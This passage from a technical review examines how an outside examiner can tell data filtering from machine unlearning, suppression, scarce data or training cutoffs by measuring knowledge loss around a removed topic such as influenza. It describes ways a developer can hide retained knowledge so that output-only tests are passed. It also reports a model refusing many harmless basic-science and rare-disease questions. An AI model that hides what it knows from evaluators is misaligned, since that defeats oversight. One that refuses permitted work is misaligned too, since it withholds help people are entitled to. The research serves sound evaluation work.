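NPO produced the gradual decline that people expect from filtering. The model lost 64% of its original score on the closest tier, 42% on tiers 1 to 5, 20% on tiers 6 to 15 and 1% on general knowledge. RMU erased the score on the closest tier and barely changed the others, so an examiner would see a sharp gap with a slightly wider boundary than the developer intended. Gradient difference greatly lowered scores throughout. The figures for the closest tier are imprecise because they move in steps of 4 points, which suggests that the tier has only 25 questions.

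Training on a retain set can preserve a model's answers to the questions in that set without preserving its knowledge of their topics (first column). NPO and gradient difference train the model on the correct answers to the retain questions. NPO's score on those questions rose from 28% to 77%, while its score on new questions from the same tiers fell from 36% to 21%. The model had apparently memorised the answers. RMU and JensUn++ instead train the model to keep its original behaviour on the retain set, and their scores on both the retain questions and the new ones stayed close to the original model's.

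This memorisation could help an examiner. A model that does unusually well on a few questions about a neighbouring topic and unusually badly on the rest might have been trained on a retain set. Filtering has no obvious way to produce this pattern. But the examiner would have to happen to ask some of the developer's own questions, or similar ones, to find it.

A better retain set can remove most of the damage. Peleg and colleagues repeated the experiment with the full SUITE training data, which adds questions from the closest tier, questions with the same form as the forget questions, and questions that use "Challenger" in other senses. It also extends the related topics to tier 10 and asks about the forgotten facts in more ways. With the narrow retain set, gradient difference had lowered the average score on all the related and general questions from 51% to 24%. With the full data, the score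 was 45%, and this 21-point improvement is larger than the difference between most methods. NPO didn't improve, scoring 41% with the narrow retain set and 40% with the full data.

The base model can matter too. In a later experiment, Peleg and colleagues unlearned four topics one after another, using the full data and settings chosen on Llama. With PDU, a method that balances forgetting and retaining automatically, Llama lost less than 1 point on the five most distant tiers, while Ministral 3 3B lost 16. PDU also removed more of the target from Ministral, so the unlearning was probably just stronger in that model. Either way, the same method produced a flat curve in one model and widespread damage in another, so it is doubtful that an examiner could identify a method from its curve.

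MMLU showed almost none of this loss. After Llama unlearned the four topics with gradient difference, its score on the closest tier fell from 44% to 17%, but its MMLU score fell only from 58.0% to 57.2%. The topics were historical events and the private lives of two celebrities, which MMLU hardly covers. MMLU has more questions relevant to hazardous biology, though still few about any one virus.

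### Damage that follows words

Some of the lost "neighbours" in SUITE share only a word with the target. Peleg and colleagues asked which letter of "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. The original model correctly answered L. After training with the narrow retain set, the gradient difference model answered S, the NPO model answered C, and the RMU model repeated the word "Answer". The RMU model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to lower-case "challenger".

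The same dependence on wording helps to explain RMU's sharp gap. Questions that named the disaster recovered only 4% of the target facts from the RMU model. When Peleg and colleagues added indirect questions, which might ask about "the disaster of January 1986", the share rose to 80%. Most of the facts were therefore still in the weights, and the model probably failed on the closest tier more because the questions named the shuttle than because it had lost knowledge of the shuttle's history. Peleg and colleagues count a fact as known if any rewording of its question elicits the answer. This makes recovery easier, but the direct questions were reworded too.

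An examiner can ask about each influenza fact with and without the virus's name. A model that never learned the fact should fail both ways, except when it guesses correctly. If it answers only when the name is missing, it has the knowledge and something about the name blocks the answer. Comparing plain with specialist wording is less useful, because a filter that looks for technical terms may leave news articles in place. A filtered model could then know a fact in plain language and fail when the question uses specialist vocabulary.

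Open-ended answers can also expose unlearning. After Llama unlearned the four topics, 84% of the gradient difference model's answers about them were gibberish, as were 80% of PDU's and 25% of NPO's, compared with 0.4% of the original model's. The filtered medical models in the previous section gave wrong but readable answers. JensUn++ produced no gibberish because Peleg and colleagues had trained it to say that it could not verify the information. An examiner could mistake that reply for real ignorance much more easily than gibberish. With the full retain set, JensUn++ also did little damage to nearby knowledge, as scores fell about 5 points on the closest tier and 2 or 3 points elsewhere.

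### Below the level of a never-taught model

The measurements so far compare the unlearned model with the same model before unlearning, which shows what unlearning removed. Comparing it with a model that never learned the facts is more useful for telling unlearning from filtering. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) made this comparison using small models and invented people.

Kaleem invented 156 people and assigned each person one of 12 birth cities. GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B, with 596 million, learned the cities of 108 of them. Kaleem then made each model unlearn the cities of 48 of those people and retain the cities of the other 60. The remaining 48 people were controls whom no model was taught about. A never-taught model was trained in the same way as the original, but only on the 60 retained people.

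Kaleem also built models that certainly still contained the facts, because their lower layers were frozen during unlearning and kept information about the cities, whatever the model answered. These models were almost indistinguishable from the never-taught one by their choice of city. With a forgotten person picked at random for each model, the chance that the frozen-layer model does better was between 0.51 and 0.58, counting ties as half, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

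The probability of the correct city was far more revealing. Kaleem reports its natural logarithm in nats, the unit used for loss. The never-taught GPT-2 gave the correct city an average of −9 nats, a probability of about 1 in 8,000. GPT-2 models unlearned with NPO gave it −33 and −36 nats, or less than 1 in 100 trillion. Every unlearned model Kaleem tested was well below the never-taught level.

NPO's formula helps to explain why it overshoots. With the setting Kaleem used, the strength of its push, compared with the start of training, is

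2 / (1 + e^(0.1 × d))

where d is how many nats the answer has fallen below its level in the original model. The original GPT-2 knew the cities almost perfectly, so it would match the never-taught model after falling about 9 nats. At that point, NPO would still be pushing at 58% of its initial strength, if the loss covers only the answer. The strength drops to 7% at 33 nats, close to where the models ended up.

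The controls fell too. The table gives the average drop, in nats, below the never-taught model, both for people whose cities the model had unlearned and for people it had never learned about. The last column gives the neighbour-to-target ratio.

| Model and method | Unlearned people | Never-learned people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, NPO, first run | 23.7 | 15.9 | 67% |
| GPT-2, NPO, second run | 26.5 | 16.8 | 63% |
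| Qwen3, NPO, first run | 37.6 | 11.4 | 30% |
| Qwen3, NPO, second run | 46.1 | 14.6 | 32% |
| Qwen3, NPO, third run | 23.2 | 10.0 | 43% |
| Qwen3, RMU | 7.8 | 1.2 | 15% |

The models had no knowledge of the controls to lose, so NPO must have changed how they respond to this kind of question. They had apparently become less likely to name a city after "was born in", whoever the person was. A similar change may explain some of the loss that ripple curves show near a target. RMU's effect on the controls could be due to chance, since its confidence interval ran from a drop of 3.9 nats to a gain of 1.5.

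A model can give the right answer a very low probability and still rank it above the wrong ones. Kaleem's frozen-layer models still chose the right city slightly more often than the never-taught model did, so unlearning probably lowered the probability of most city names for these people, not just the right ones. On a multiple-choice test, such a model may look as if it is guessing. None of Che and colleagues' eight models scored clearly below chance (25%) on WMDP-Bio.

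Even a score of 25%, which is chance with four options, can be suspicious on this test, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models stayed above chance when the prompt listed all four options, probably with the help of clues like answer length. If Che and colleagues used the same format, their models had lost both the biology and the ability to use the clues. An examiner could check for this by including questions that a model can guess from the options alone, which would otherwise be left out.

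Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the city from a model's activations, recovered little more from Kaleem's models unlearned with NPO or RMU than from the never-taught one. But when Kaleem retrained the unlearned models on half of the forgotten people, their accuracy on the other half rose more than a never-taught model's did, so some information about the missing facts had survived in a form the probes couldn't detect. An examiner needs access to the weights to run the probes, and at least a fine-tuning service to do the retraining.

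Kaleem cites a second study as independent support for the low probabilities, but the cited figure shows the opposite. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught nine small models invented facts, in five training runs each. From each run they made 16 or 20 versions with some of the facts unlearned, 820 in all, and compared these with retrained models that had never seen those facts. Among versions that matched the retrained model on the wording used in training, reworded questions gave a loss 2.82 nats below the level expected of a model that never learned the facts. A lower loss means a higher probability, so these versions still knew something about the facts.

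Another of Yang and Yeung's results does support Kaleem. Gradient ascent (the part of gradient difference that raises the loss on the forget set) and NPO raised the loss on the forgotten facts far above the retrained model's, even after a search over 32 combinations of settings. They also lowered the loss on the retained facts to nearly zero, compared with about 2.4 in the retrained model. This near-zero loss looks like the memorisation in Peleg and colleagues' NPO model. The two results are compatible because overshooting depends on the method, its strength and the wording of the question. Yang and Yeung's tests still found traces of the forgotten facts in 77% to 87% of the candidates made with loss-based methods.

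Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain Kaleem's gaps, which were 8 nats or more. When Yang and Yeung retrained their reference models several times, scores for 90% of individual facts changed by less than about 1 nat in a typical model family and less than 3 nats in the noisiest. But Kaleem's result comes from two very small models, with 48 forgotten people and a single one-word fact about each.

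An outside examiner has no model that was never taught about influenza to compare against, and Yang and Yeung show why invented facts are a poor substitute. On TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, a model retrained without some of the facts had a loss of 0.5 to 2 on them, because it could infer much of the answer from the style of the others. Its loss on newly invented questions was about 8. A model that never read about influenza could likewise infer some true facts about it from other viruses, but not facts about a made-up virus. It should therefore give true answers about influenza a higher probability than equally specific answers about the made-up virus. If the examined model gives the true answers a much lower probability, that points to unlearning, but the examiner learns little if it gives them a higher one.

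This test requires the model's probabilities for answers that the examiner chooses, and a careful developer could defeat it. Yang and Yeung took models that still knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the score of each answer the model was meant to forget, before the model converted its scores into probabilities. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every test that used only its outputs.

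## Other causes of a sharp gap or a gradual decline

Filtering and unlearning can each produce a sharp gap or a gradual decline, but so can other things. Developers can reverse training during pretraining, or apply one removal on top of another. A model may also have little knowledge of a topic because the topic was rare or recent in the training data. And sometimes the test fails to detect the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts.

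### Reversing training during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a kind of unlearning during pretraining. They removed the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web pages and trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters on the rest. In most of the main runs, they interrupted pretraining every 50 steps for one reversed step that made medical passages less probable. These reversed steps used only the documents that their classifier rated most medical, which held 5% of all tokens. They used no retain set, because the ordinary steps in between protect other subjects.

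Glarou and Jaggi call the reversed steps suppression, but not in the earlier sense of withholding knowledge, since a filtered model has little medical knowledge to withhold. They also tried the reversed steps on unfiltered data, where the model learns medicine from the ordinary steps and the reversed ones push it away from medicine. That did more damage to the model's performance on general text for the same effect, and they suspect that a large model might keep the medical knowledge anyway.

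A model trained with DETER looks unlearned. At 521 million parameters, filtering alone raised the loss on medical papers by 0.23, so the typical probability of the right token fell by about a fifth. Filtering with DETER raised the loss by 11.1, which divides that probability by about 66,000. Like Kaleem's unlearned models, the DETER model does far worse than a model that was never taught the topic. An examiner who measured the probabilities would suspect unlearning, while the developer could truthfully say that it had filtered the data. Testing the base version wouldn't show which method was used, because DETER's reversed steps come before post-training.

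The neighbour-to-target ratio is not much help either. For the smallest models, Glarou and Jaggi divided the rise in loss on biology preprints by the rise on medical papers. Filtering alone gave 129%, and filtering with DETER gave 111%. Two versions that reversed training only on the medical tokens within each document gave 104% and 112%. With a different optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights), filtering alone gave 141%, filtering with DETER gave 108%, and the two token-level versions gave 101% and 103%. They give no ratio for DETER without filtering.

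In all these cases, the loss rose more on the neighbouring subject than on the target. The filter probably explains much of this. Glarou and Jaggi set it to catch 99% of medical documents, which reduced its precision to 45%. More than half of what it discarded was therefore not medical, and much of that may have been biology.

The ratio is much smaller for the same models on exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on the text of the correct answer, without showing the models any answer options. In the smallest models, the ratio of biology to medicine was 32% for filtering and 25% for filtering with DETER. The table compares the 521-million-parameter models with an unfiltered model.

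| Method | Rise in loss, biology questions | Rise in loss, medical questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.42 | 1.37 | 31% |
| Token filtering | 0.73 | 2.64 | 28% |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 1.12 | 5.35 | 21% |
| Document filtering with DETER | 0.80 | 5.33 | 15% |

A detail of the training code can matter more than the choice of method. Optimisers keep running averages of past gradients. When Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for the ordinary and the reversed steps of a 224-million-parameter model, the ratio on papers was 25%, but with shared averages it was 214%, although the loss on general text was the same. An examiner relying on the ratio would wrongly conclude that the two models were trained with different methods.

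Retraining the model on the topic is a better way to tell DETER from later unlearning. The filtered 521-million-parameter model needed 0.12 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on them. The filtered model that had also undergone RMU needed 0.16 million, and the DETER model needed 1.58 million. Without a matching filtered model, an outside examiner couldn't tell that 1.58 million is a lot, but could compare the number of tokens needed for influenza and for an equally obscure topic in the same model. This test requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service. The evidence comes from small models that Glarou and Jaggi pretrained once each.

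### One removal on top of another

The third row of the table shows two removals combined, since Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models they had already filtered. RMU added 3.98 to the loss on medical questions and 0.70 to the loss on biology questions, a ratio of 18%. These increases came on top of the filter's, which had a ratio of 31%. The combined curve has a deep drop at the target and a shallower one around it. An examiner could easily attribute the whole curve to unlearning and miss the filter.

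Retraining can distinguish the effects of filtering from those of unlearning with RMU. By the time the filtered and unlearned model had relearned enough to match the unfiltered model on medical papers, its excess loss on medical questions had fallen from 5.35 to 1.63. At the same point, the excess loss of the model that had only been filtered was 1.54. On biology questions, the two models' excess losses were 0.67 and 0.66. Retraining had removed almost all of RMU's effect, but the filter's effect remained. A model that had been unlearned but never filtered should recover further, since it originally learned the medicine.

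A developer can also filter a topic out of the training data and then train the model to refuse questions about it, which Rathi and Radford showed to be possible. An examiner is then likely to make the opposite mistake and take the refusals as a sign of hidden knowledge, when the model may have very little. The questions it does answer, perhaps after some rewording, provide better evidence. If it does no better than chance on those, while models that merely refuse do well, the knowledge is probably missing. Testing the base version would show this more directly.

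### Topics that are rare in the training data

A small model can show a gradual decline around an obscure topic that nobody removed. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, and larger models know rarer facts. Suppose the examiner uses a larger model as the reference. Both models know that mitochondria supply energy, so the knowledge-delta there is near zero. The larger model knows much more about an obscure virus and its equally obscure relatives, so the curve slopes as it would after filtering. Ordinary post-training can add to the effect, because models lose some isolated facts over successive rounds of fine-tuning, according to the same paper.

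The examiner can test for this cause by using the botany comparison suggested earlier, but with topics as rare as the target, such as the mosses of one region. If the small model falls equally far behind on those topics, its size or weak training is enough to explain the curve.

Scarcity can also leave a sharp gap. In the experiments with invented biographies described earlier, Gu and colleagues found a threshold in model size as well as in the biographies' share of the training data. With the data mixture fixed, models below a certain size memorised almost none of the biographies, and slightly larger models memorised most of them. The data threshold also appeared in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, far larger than the earlier ones.

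This could look exactly like a precise filter, or like suppression. It is most likely where the facts sit in one uniform source and all appear about equally often, as in a database of influenza strains. Specialised sources can be a tiny part of the training text. Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the tokens for OLMo 2, according to Gu and colleagues. They also found that models memorised more biographies when the training data contained only a random subset of them, because each remaining one then appeared more often. Cutting a dataset can therefore improve a model's knowledge of what is left.

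In this case, the examiner should test a larger model from the same developer. If it answers questions about the strains correctly and the smaller one can't answer any, although the two score similarly on common facts, the smaller model's limited capacity is a likely explanation. However, the developer may have filtered only the smaller model's data. If neither model can answer the questions, the comparison doesn't show whether capacity is the cause.

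### Events close to the end of the training data

Every model has a training cutoff, the date at which its data ends, and its knowledge often thins out well before then. An examiner who asks about the spread of H5N1 influenza through American dairy cattle in 2024 might find that a model knows nothing about it but a great deal about rhinoviruses. The model's data may simply end before the outbreak, even though the gap looks like suppression.

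Measurements differ on how a model's knowledge falls off near its training cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, chosen so that nobody could have known the answers in advance. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find the dates at which the average dropped. The average for xAI's Grok-4 was 1.67 until November 2024 and then fell steeply. Claude Sonnet 4's fell in two stages, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. gpt-oss-120b's fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, almost a year before the cutoff OpenAI had declared.

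The algorithm looks for flat stretches separated by jumps, so it would turn even a smooth decline into steps. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions on points where a new medical guideline had changed an older one. Accuracy fell in roughly a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear more often in training data because other texts have had more time to cite them. A new recommendation may also be easier to guess than the name of a person in the news, which would help models with guidelines published after their cutoff.

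Older studies also suggest that the training data can cause a decline. *Dated Data* (2024) reports that models trained on the Pile, a public dataset whose last web crawl was in early 2020, have rising loss on newspaper articles from that time onward. In *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), every model's accuracy fell faster on news questions dated from about September 2021 onward, perhaps because common training sets contain less text from later periods.

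The examiner can check whether a training cutoff caused the gap by sorting the questions by when each fact became known. A cutoff weakens recent facts in every field but leaves decades-old facts about influenza intact, while a filter for influenza removes old and new facts about the virus without affecting recent news about football. Asking the model for its cutoff is unreliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021.

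Model size also affects the scores and the timing of the drops. Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters averaged 1.11 on the earliest events, while the version with 4 billion averaged 0.36. The algorithm placed the larger model's last drop in May 2024 and the smaller one's only drop in January.

Some of what looks like a cutoff may be suppression. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a developer may train a model to decline questions about events after a declared date even if pretraining included later text, so they counted refusals separately. Grok-4's rate of refusals and evasive answers rose from 6.5% to 77% across its drop.

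### Refusals scored as ignorance

Most test software looks for an answer letter in the model's reply and marks anything else wrong. A model that refuses harmless questions about neighbouring topics therefore scores lower on them, even though the knowledge is still there.

Refusals can greatly lower a model's test score. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 1,273 questions from MedQA, a test based on the American medical licensing exams. It scored 79.7%, while three other models scored 94% to 96%. But it refused 17.4% of the questions, and it answered 96.6% of the rest correctly. All three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions it missed, so difficulty doesn't explain the misses.

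The refusals were also concentrated in the basic-science part of the exam, which accounted for 92.3% of the refused questions but 45.1% of the answered ones. The model therefore refused about 30% of the basic-science questions and 3% of the others. If it was equally accurate on both kinds when it answered, its raw scores would be about 67% on basic science and 94% on clinical questions. To an examiner, the model would appear to have lost much of its prerequisite knowledge, as if a broad filter had removed it.

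Refusals don't always follow an obvious boundary. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 99.4% of the cases. It refused nearly all cases of inherited metabolic disorders in children, and the few cases it answered mostly involved autoimmune diseases in adults. With a more neutral prompt, it answered 9.3% of the cases it had refused. Its first diagnosis was right in 39% of these, compared with 21% to 28% for the other models on the full test, though the cases it answered may have been easier.

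Examiners can detect this cause by separately recording refusals, blank replies and any signal that the provider blocked the answer. In a second test of specialist medicine, 87% of Fable 5's refusals contained no text. The score on answered questions could be too high if a model tends to refuse questions it doesn't know the answer to, so examiners can also calculate the lowest and highest possible scores. Fable 5's MedQA score would be 79.7% if it had got every refused question wrong and 97.2% if it had got them all right. Counting refusals as wrong can also push a score below chance. A model that knows nothing and refuses 40% of four-option questions should get about 15%.

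An "I don't know" option can also make a model seem to know less than it does. On Guan and colleagues' questions, which included this option, GPT-4o scored only 45% and GPT-4.1 scored 71%. But GPT-4o chose "I don't know" 37% of the time, while GPT-4.1 never did. When they chose a medical answer, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time and GPT-4.1 78%.

Many models rarely refuse harmless biology questions. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam answered 97.2% of 144 harmless questions from BioTIER, some of them on sensitive subjects, and the models compared with it answered 97.7% to 100%. An examiner therefore has to count refusals rather than assume they explain a low score. *BioTIER* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 models in which those that blocked more toxic requests also rejected more harmless ones.

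The date in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, can trigger refusals. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that dates such as 1941 lowered the scores of Llama 3.2 3B. In 61% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model refused to answer, often because it questioned the date. The other model families in the study showed no such refusals. Giving the examined model and the reference model the same current date avoids the problem.

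### Questions that need no knowledge of the topic

A complete removal will look partial if the model can find the right option by elimination. For example, a model with no knowledge of the subject might get 80% right on the 405 WMDP-Bio questions that O'Brien and colleagues dropped and guess on the other 868, which would give it a score of about 42%. That is 28 points below a reference model at 70%, but the loss would be 45 points if every question required knowledge. If the model also lost 5 points on neighbouring topics, the ratio of neighbouring loss to target loss would be 18% instead of 11%, and the result would resemble that of a filter that let some documents through.

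If the clues are in the neighbouring questions instead, they hide real losses there, and a gradual decline looks like a sharp gap.

Shuffling the answer options corrects for a model's preference for certain letters, but it doesn't remove clues in the wording of the options. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) looked at 172 WMDP-Bio questions that the small model Gemma 2B got right in all 24 possible orders of the options. On 39 of them, the model was still right in all 24 orders after the researchers deleted the question. It also tended to choose options such as "All of the above", which are usually correct in that test.

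The examiner should run each band of questions again with the question text deleted, leaving only the answer options. If these scores differ between the bands, part of the slope comes from the options.

A model can sometimes infer the right answer even when it has no multiple-choice options to pick from. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), models that had never trained on some of the TOFU facts still answered a considerable number of questions about them correctly. A few correct answers about influenza are therefore weak evidence that a model trained on influenza texts.

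### Neighbours that share only a word

*Haemophilus influenzae* is a bacterium that got its name when doctors thought it caused the flu. It has little else to do with the influenza virus, but a search for related articles could still rank it close to influenza, and a model may fail on questions about it because of its name.

Peleg and colleagues measured this effect in the models that had unlearned the *Challenger* disaster with the narrow retain set. They asked questions that used words from the topic in another context, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean. The original model got 70% right, the NPO model 58%, the RMU model 56% and the gradient difference model 42%. Gradient difference also lowered the score from 36% to 6% on questions similar in form to those about the disaster, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres.

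When such questions are among the nearest neighbours, the model's lower scores on them look like a gradual decline in related knowledge. The examiner can label these questions in advance and score them separately. But separate scores don't identify the cause, since a filter that searches for "influenza" would also discard articles about the bacterium Haemophilus influenzae.

*BLUR* (2025) contains a test that could separate the two. It takes exam questions on unrelated subjects and replaces wrong options with terms from the unlearned topic. In an algebra question, for example, the wrong answer "2" becomes "Mpro", the name of a coronavirus enzyme. The right answer, 4, stays the same, but some unlearned models then answer incorrectly or at random.

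An examiner could put "neuraminidase" into the wrong options of a few hundred algebra questions, and an invented enzyme name into the same places in a second copy. A model that never read about influenza should do about equally well on both. If the tested model does worse only on the copy with the real name, filtering alone is an unlikely explanation. If it scores the same on both, unlearning is still possible, because some unlearning methods don't make a model do worse when a single word from the topic appears.

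## Judging a model of unknown history: a worked example

Suppose the examiner expands the influenza test to five bands. Each band has 600 questions, five on each of 120 topics. The reference model is similar but still knows about influenza, and neither model refuses any question. All the scores are invented.

| Questions about | Reference model | Examined model | Knowledge-delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
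| Influenza | 70% | 28% | 42 points | 35 to 49 |
| Adjacent topics | 72% | 66% | 6 points | 1 to 11 |
| Prerequisites | 80% | 79% | 1 point | −3 to 5 |
| General biology | 78% | 78% | 0 points | −4 to 4 |
| Unrelated subjects | 75% | 75% | 0 points | −5 to 5 |

The intervals use the correlations assumed in Section 2, except on influenza. There they use a correlation of zero between the two models' answers, because a model that is guessing gets a random set of questions right.

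The neighbour-to-target ratio is 6/42, or about 0.14. It stays at about 0.14 if the examiner measures each loss as a share of the reference model's margin over guessing. The ratio's 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.27, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the adjacent questions.

These intervals cover only the chance error in the test. A reference model from another developer may also differ for reasons unrelated to removal. If such differences have a standard deviation of 4 points on a band like this one, the interval for the adjacent loss widens to between −3 and 15, so the model may have lost nothing there.

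Either suppression or filtering could explain these scores. A sharp gap is commonly taken as a sign of suppression, but under the exposure model from Section 3, a filter that removed 60% of the text on adjacent topics would also cause a 6-point loss. The examiner needs to know how often each kind of removal leaves a ratio this low, and can learn that only from models whose history is known.

### Calibrating on models of known history

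A rule that sounds reasonable can fail on known cases. Kaleem once judged that an unlearned model had changed specifically on the forgotten facts if its activations moved at least 1.5 times as far on those facts as on controls. He then tried this rule on LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could use to read a concept. LEACE failed at every layer of GPT-2, with ratios of 1.08 to 1.40. A Qwen3 model whose lower layers still held all the facts passed at the last layer, with a ratio of 1.60. An examiner who decides in advance that any neighbour-to-target ratio below 0.2 means unlearning takes the same risk.

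Two public collections can supply the known cases. The first is EleutherAI's 18 models from the *Deep Ignorance* project, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Two had unfiltered data and no safeguard, eight had only data filtering, two had only circuit breaking, four had both, and two had filtered data plus false biology documents. Their pretraining differed only in the data, so an examiner can attribute a filtered model's lost knowledge to the filter. The second collection is Che and colleagues' 64 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, eight for each method (Section 5).

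The two collections of models were made to remove nearly the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from 24,453 documents in the forget set published with WMDP-Bio, and Che and colleagues took their training passages from the same source. RippleBench's biology questions start from WMDP-Bio topics, so they can test both collections. The examiner would compare each filtered model with the unfiltered one and each unlearned model with the original Llama, then calculate the ratio from adjacent topics chosen in the same way as for influenza.

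The calibration models should also resemble the examined model in other respects. Kaleem compared unlearned models only if they:

- answered at most 15% of the forgotten questions correctly;
- kept at least 80% of the original accuracy on the retained facts;
- had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) at most 20% above the original's on ordinary sentences.

Gradient difference never met these conditions in either of his two base models. The model in this example has lost nothing on unrelated subjects, so the examiner should leave out unlearned models that got worse at everything. Leaving them out makes a low ratio look more typical of unlearning, because most of them have wide damage.

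The public scores already show how much the choice of test matters. The table gives each model's loss on MMLU divided by its loss on WMDP-Bio, using EleutherAI's figures. MMLU is a poor measure of neighbouring knowledge, so these aren't true neighbour-to-target ratios. WMDP-Bio appears in both question formats described in Section 4.

| Safeguard | MMLU loss | WMDP-Bio loss, options shown | WMDP-Bio loss, answers scored separately | Ratio, options shown | Ratio, scored separately |
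|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter throughout | 1.7 | 7.6 | 11.9 | 23% | 14% |
| Keyword filter, with a classifier in the last stage | 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 1% | 1% |
| Circuit breaking | 1.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 10% | 18% |
| Circuit breaking, trained under attack | 2.2 | 15.6 | 11.9 | 14% | 18% |
| Keyword filter and circuit breaking, trained under attack | 2.8 | 15.2 | 12.4 | 19% | 23% |

The keyword filter has a higher ratio than either model that had only circuit breaking when the options are shown, but a lower one when the answers are scored separately. The MMLU losses are so small that chance could account for part of this reversal, but an examiner should still use one question format for every model. The two filters differ from each other more than the keyword filter differs from circuit breaking.

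The collections have other weaknesses as calibration sets. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scores only 43% on WMDP-Bio with the options shown, so removal can lower its score by at most about 18 points before it reaches chance. At a ratio of 0.14, the neighbouring loss would be 2.5 points, which takes thousands of questions to detect. Llama 3 8B Instruct was also trained as an assistant, but the *Deep Ignorance* models were not, and they don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves. A difference in ratio between the collections could therefore come from the base model instead of the type of removal.

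Circuit breaking appears in both collections, so the examiner can check whether it gives similar ratios in the two base models. Better still, the examiner could apply the other seven methods to the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, so that the filtered and unlearned models share one reference. EleutherAI recommends comparing unlearning with filtering in these models as future work.

There are also fewer independent examples than models. Eight saved versions from one training run are closer to one example than to eight, and all the filtered models were made with one project's filters. Giving each method or filter one vote would be fairer, but it would leave about eight votes for unlearning and only a few for filtering.

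### Direct comparisons of filtered and unlearned models

The best evidence would be a single distance-graded test run on both filtered and unlearned versions of the same model. No such study has been found, though one may exist. Rinberg and colleagues ran a distance-graded test, but only on unlearned models. O'Brien and colleagues tested both kinds, but their only questions on neighbouring topics were in high-school and college biology, and there were too few to show a small loss.

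Glarou and Jaggi come closest. They tested models of four sizes with questions on medicine, biology and general subjects. They applied RMU only to models they had already filtered, but subtracting the filter's effect gives a rough estimate of what RMU added. On the loss for correct answers, the ratio of biology to medicine ranged from 24% to 35% for the filter and from 16% to 22% for RMU's addition, and RMU's was lower at every size. This gives some support to the idea that a low ratio suggests unlearning, but the experiment covers only one filter and one method, and the filter was imprecise. The examiner also can't compare these ratios with the 0.14 in the example, because they are based on losses and the 0.14 is based on accuracies.

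In their Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues compared filtering with RMU by retraining the models on biology. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens to return to the ordinary model's loss on biology, while the model with the narrow filter needed 85 million. This suggests that RMU had left much of the knowledge in place, but it doesn't show how the two methods affected neighbouring subjects.

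### Turning the counts into odds

Suppose the examiner manages to assemble ten unlearned and ten filtered models that match the examined model well enough. Six of the unlearned models and three of the filtered ones have a ratio of 0.14 or lower. (These counts are invented too.) Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the test = odds before the test × (0.6 / 0.3)

If unlearning and filtering seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of unlearning, or a probability of 67%.

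Even odds may be the wrong starting point. The developer in this example says it filtered influenza out of the training data, and several real developers report filtering. An examiner who began at 3 to 1 in favour of filtering would still favour it after the test, at 3 to 2.

The calculation also leaves out every other explanation. Suppose the examiner initially gives filtering and unlearning 40% each and leaves 20% for everything else, such as scarce training data or a model trained to answer wrongly. If 30% of models with those other histories would also have a ratio this low, the probability of unlearning falls from 67% to 57%.

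Ten models of each kind is also a very small sample. The 95% interval for the factor of 2 runs from about 0.7 to 5.9, so the result might even favour filtering. One more filtered model with a low ratio would reduce the factor to 1.5. Counting every ratio up to 0.14 also treats a ratio of 0.01 as equivalent to the one observed. With more models, the examiner could count only those with ratios close to 0.14.

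Current frontier models are also much larger than any of these calibration models. If filtering does less damage to related knowledge as models grow, as Section 4 suggested, low ratios will be more common among large filtered models, and the factor will be smaller than the calibration indicates.

### Adding a second sign

Section 3 predicted that in a filtered model the losses should follow removed share more closely than similarity. For the methods that work on activations, the losses should follow how closely a question resembles the forget set. To check this, the examiner divides the adjacent questions into four equal groups, using embeddings for similarity and a plausible filter run on public web text for removed share. The invented losses are:

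| | High removed share | Low removed share |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar to influenza | 11 points | 9 points |
| Less similar | 3 points | 1 point |

Similarity makes a difference of 8 points and removed share only 2, so the pattern looks more like unlearning. But with 600 questions, the interval for the 8-point difference runs from about −2 to 18. Suppose the examiner therefore writes 1,400 more adjacent questions from virology textbooks and papers, and the pattern stays the same. The interval for the 8-point difference narrows to 3 to 13, and the interval for the neighbour-to-target ratio narrows to 0.08 to 0.22.

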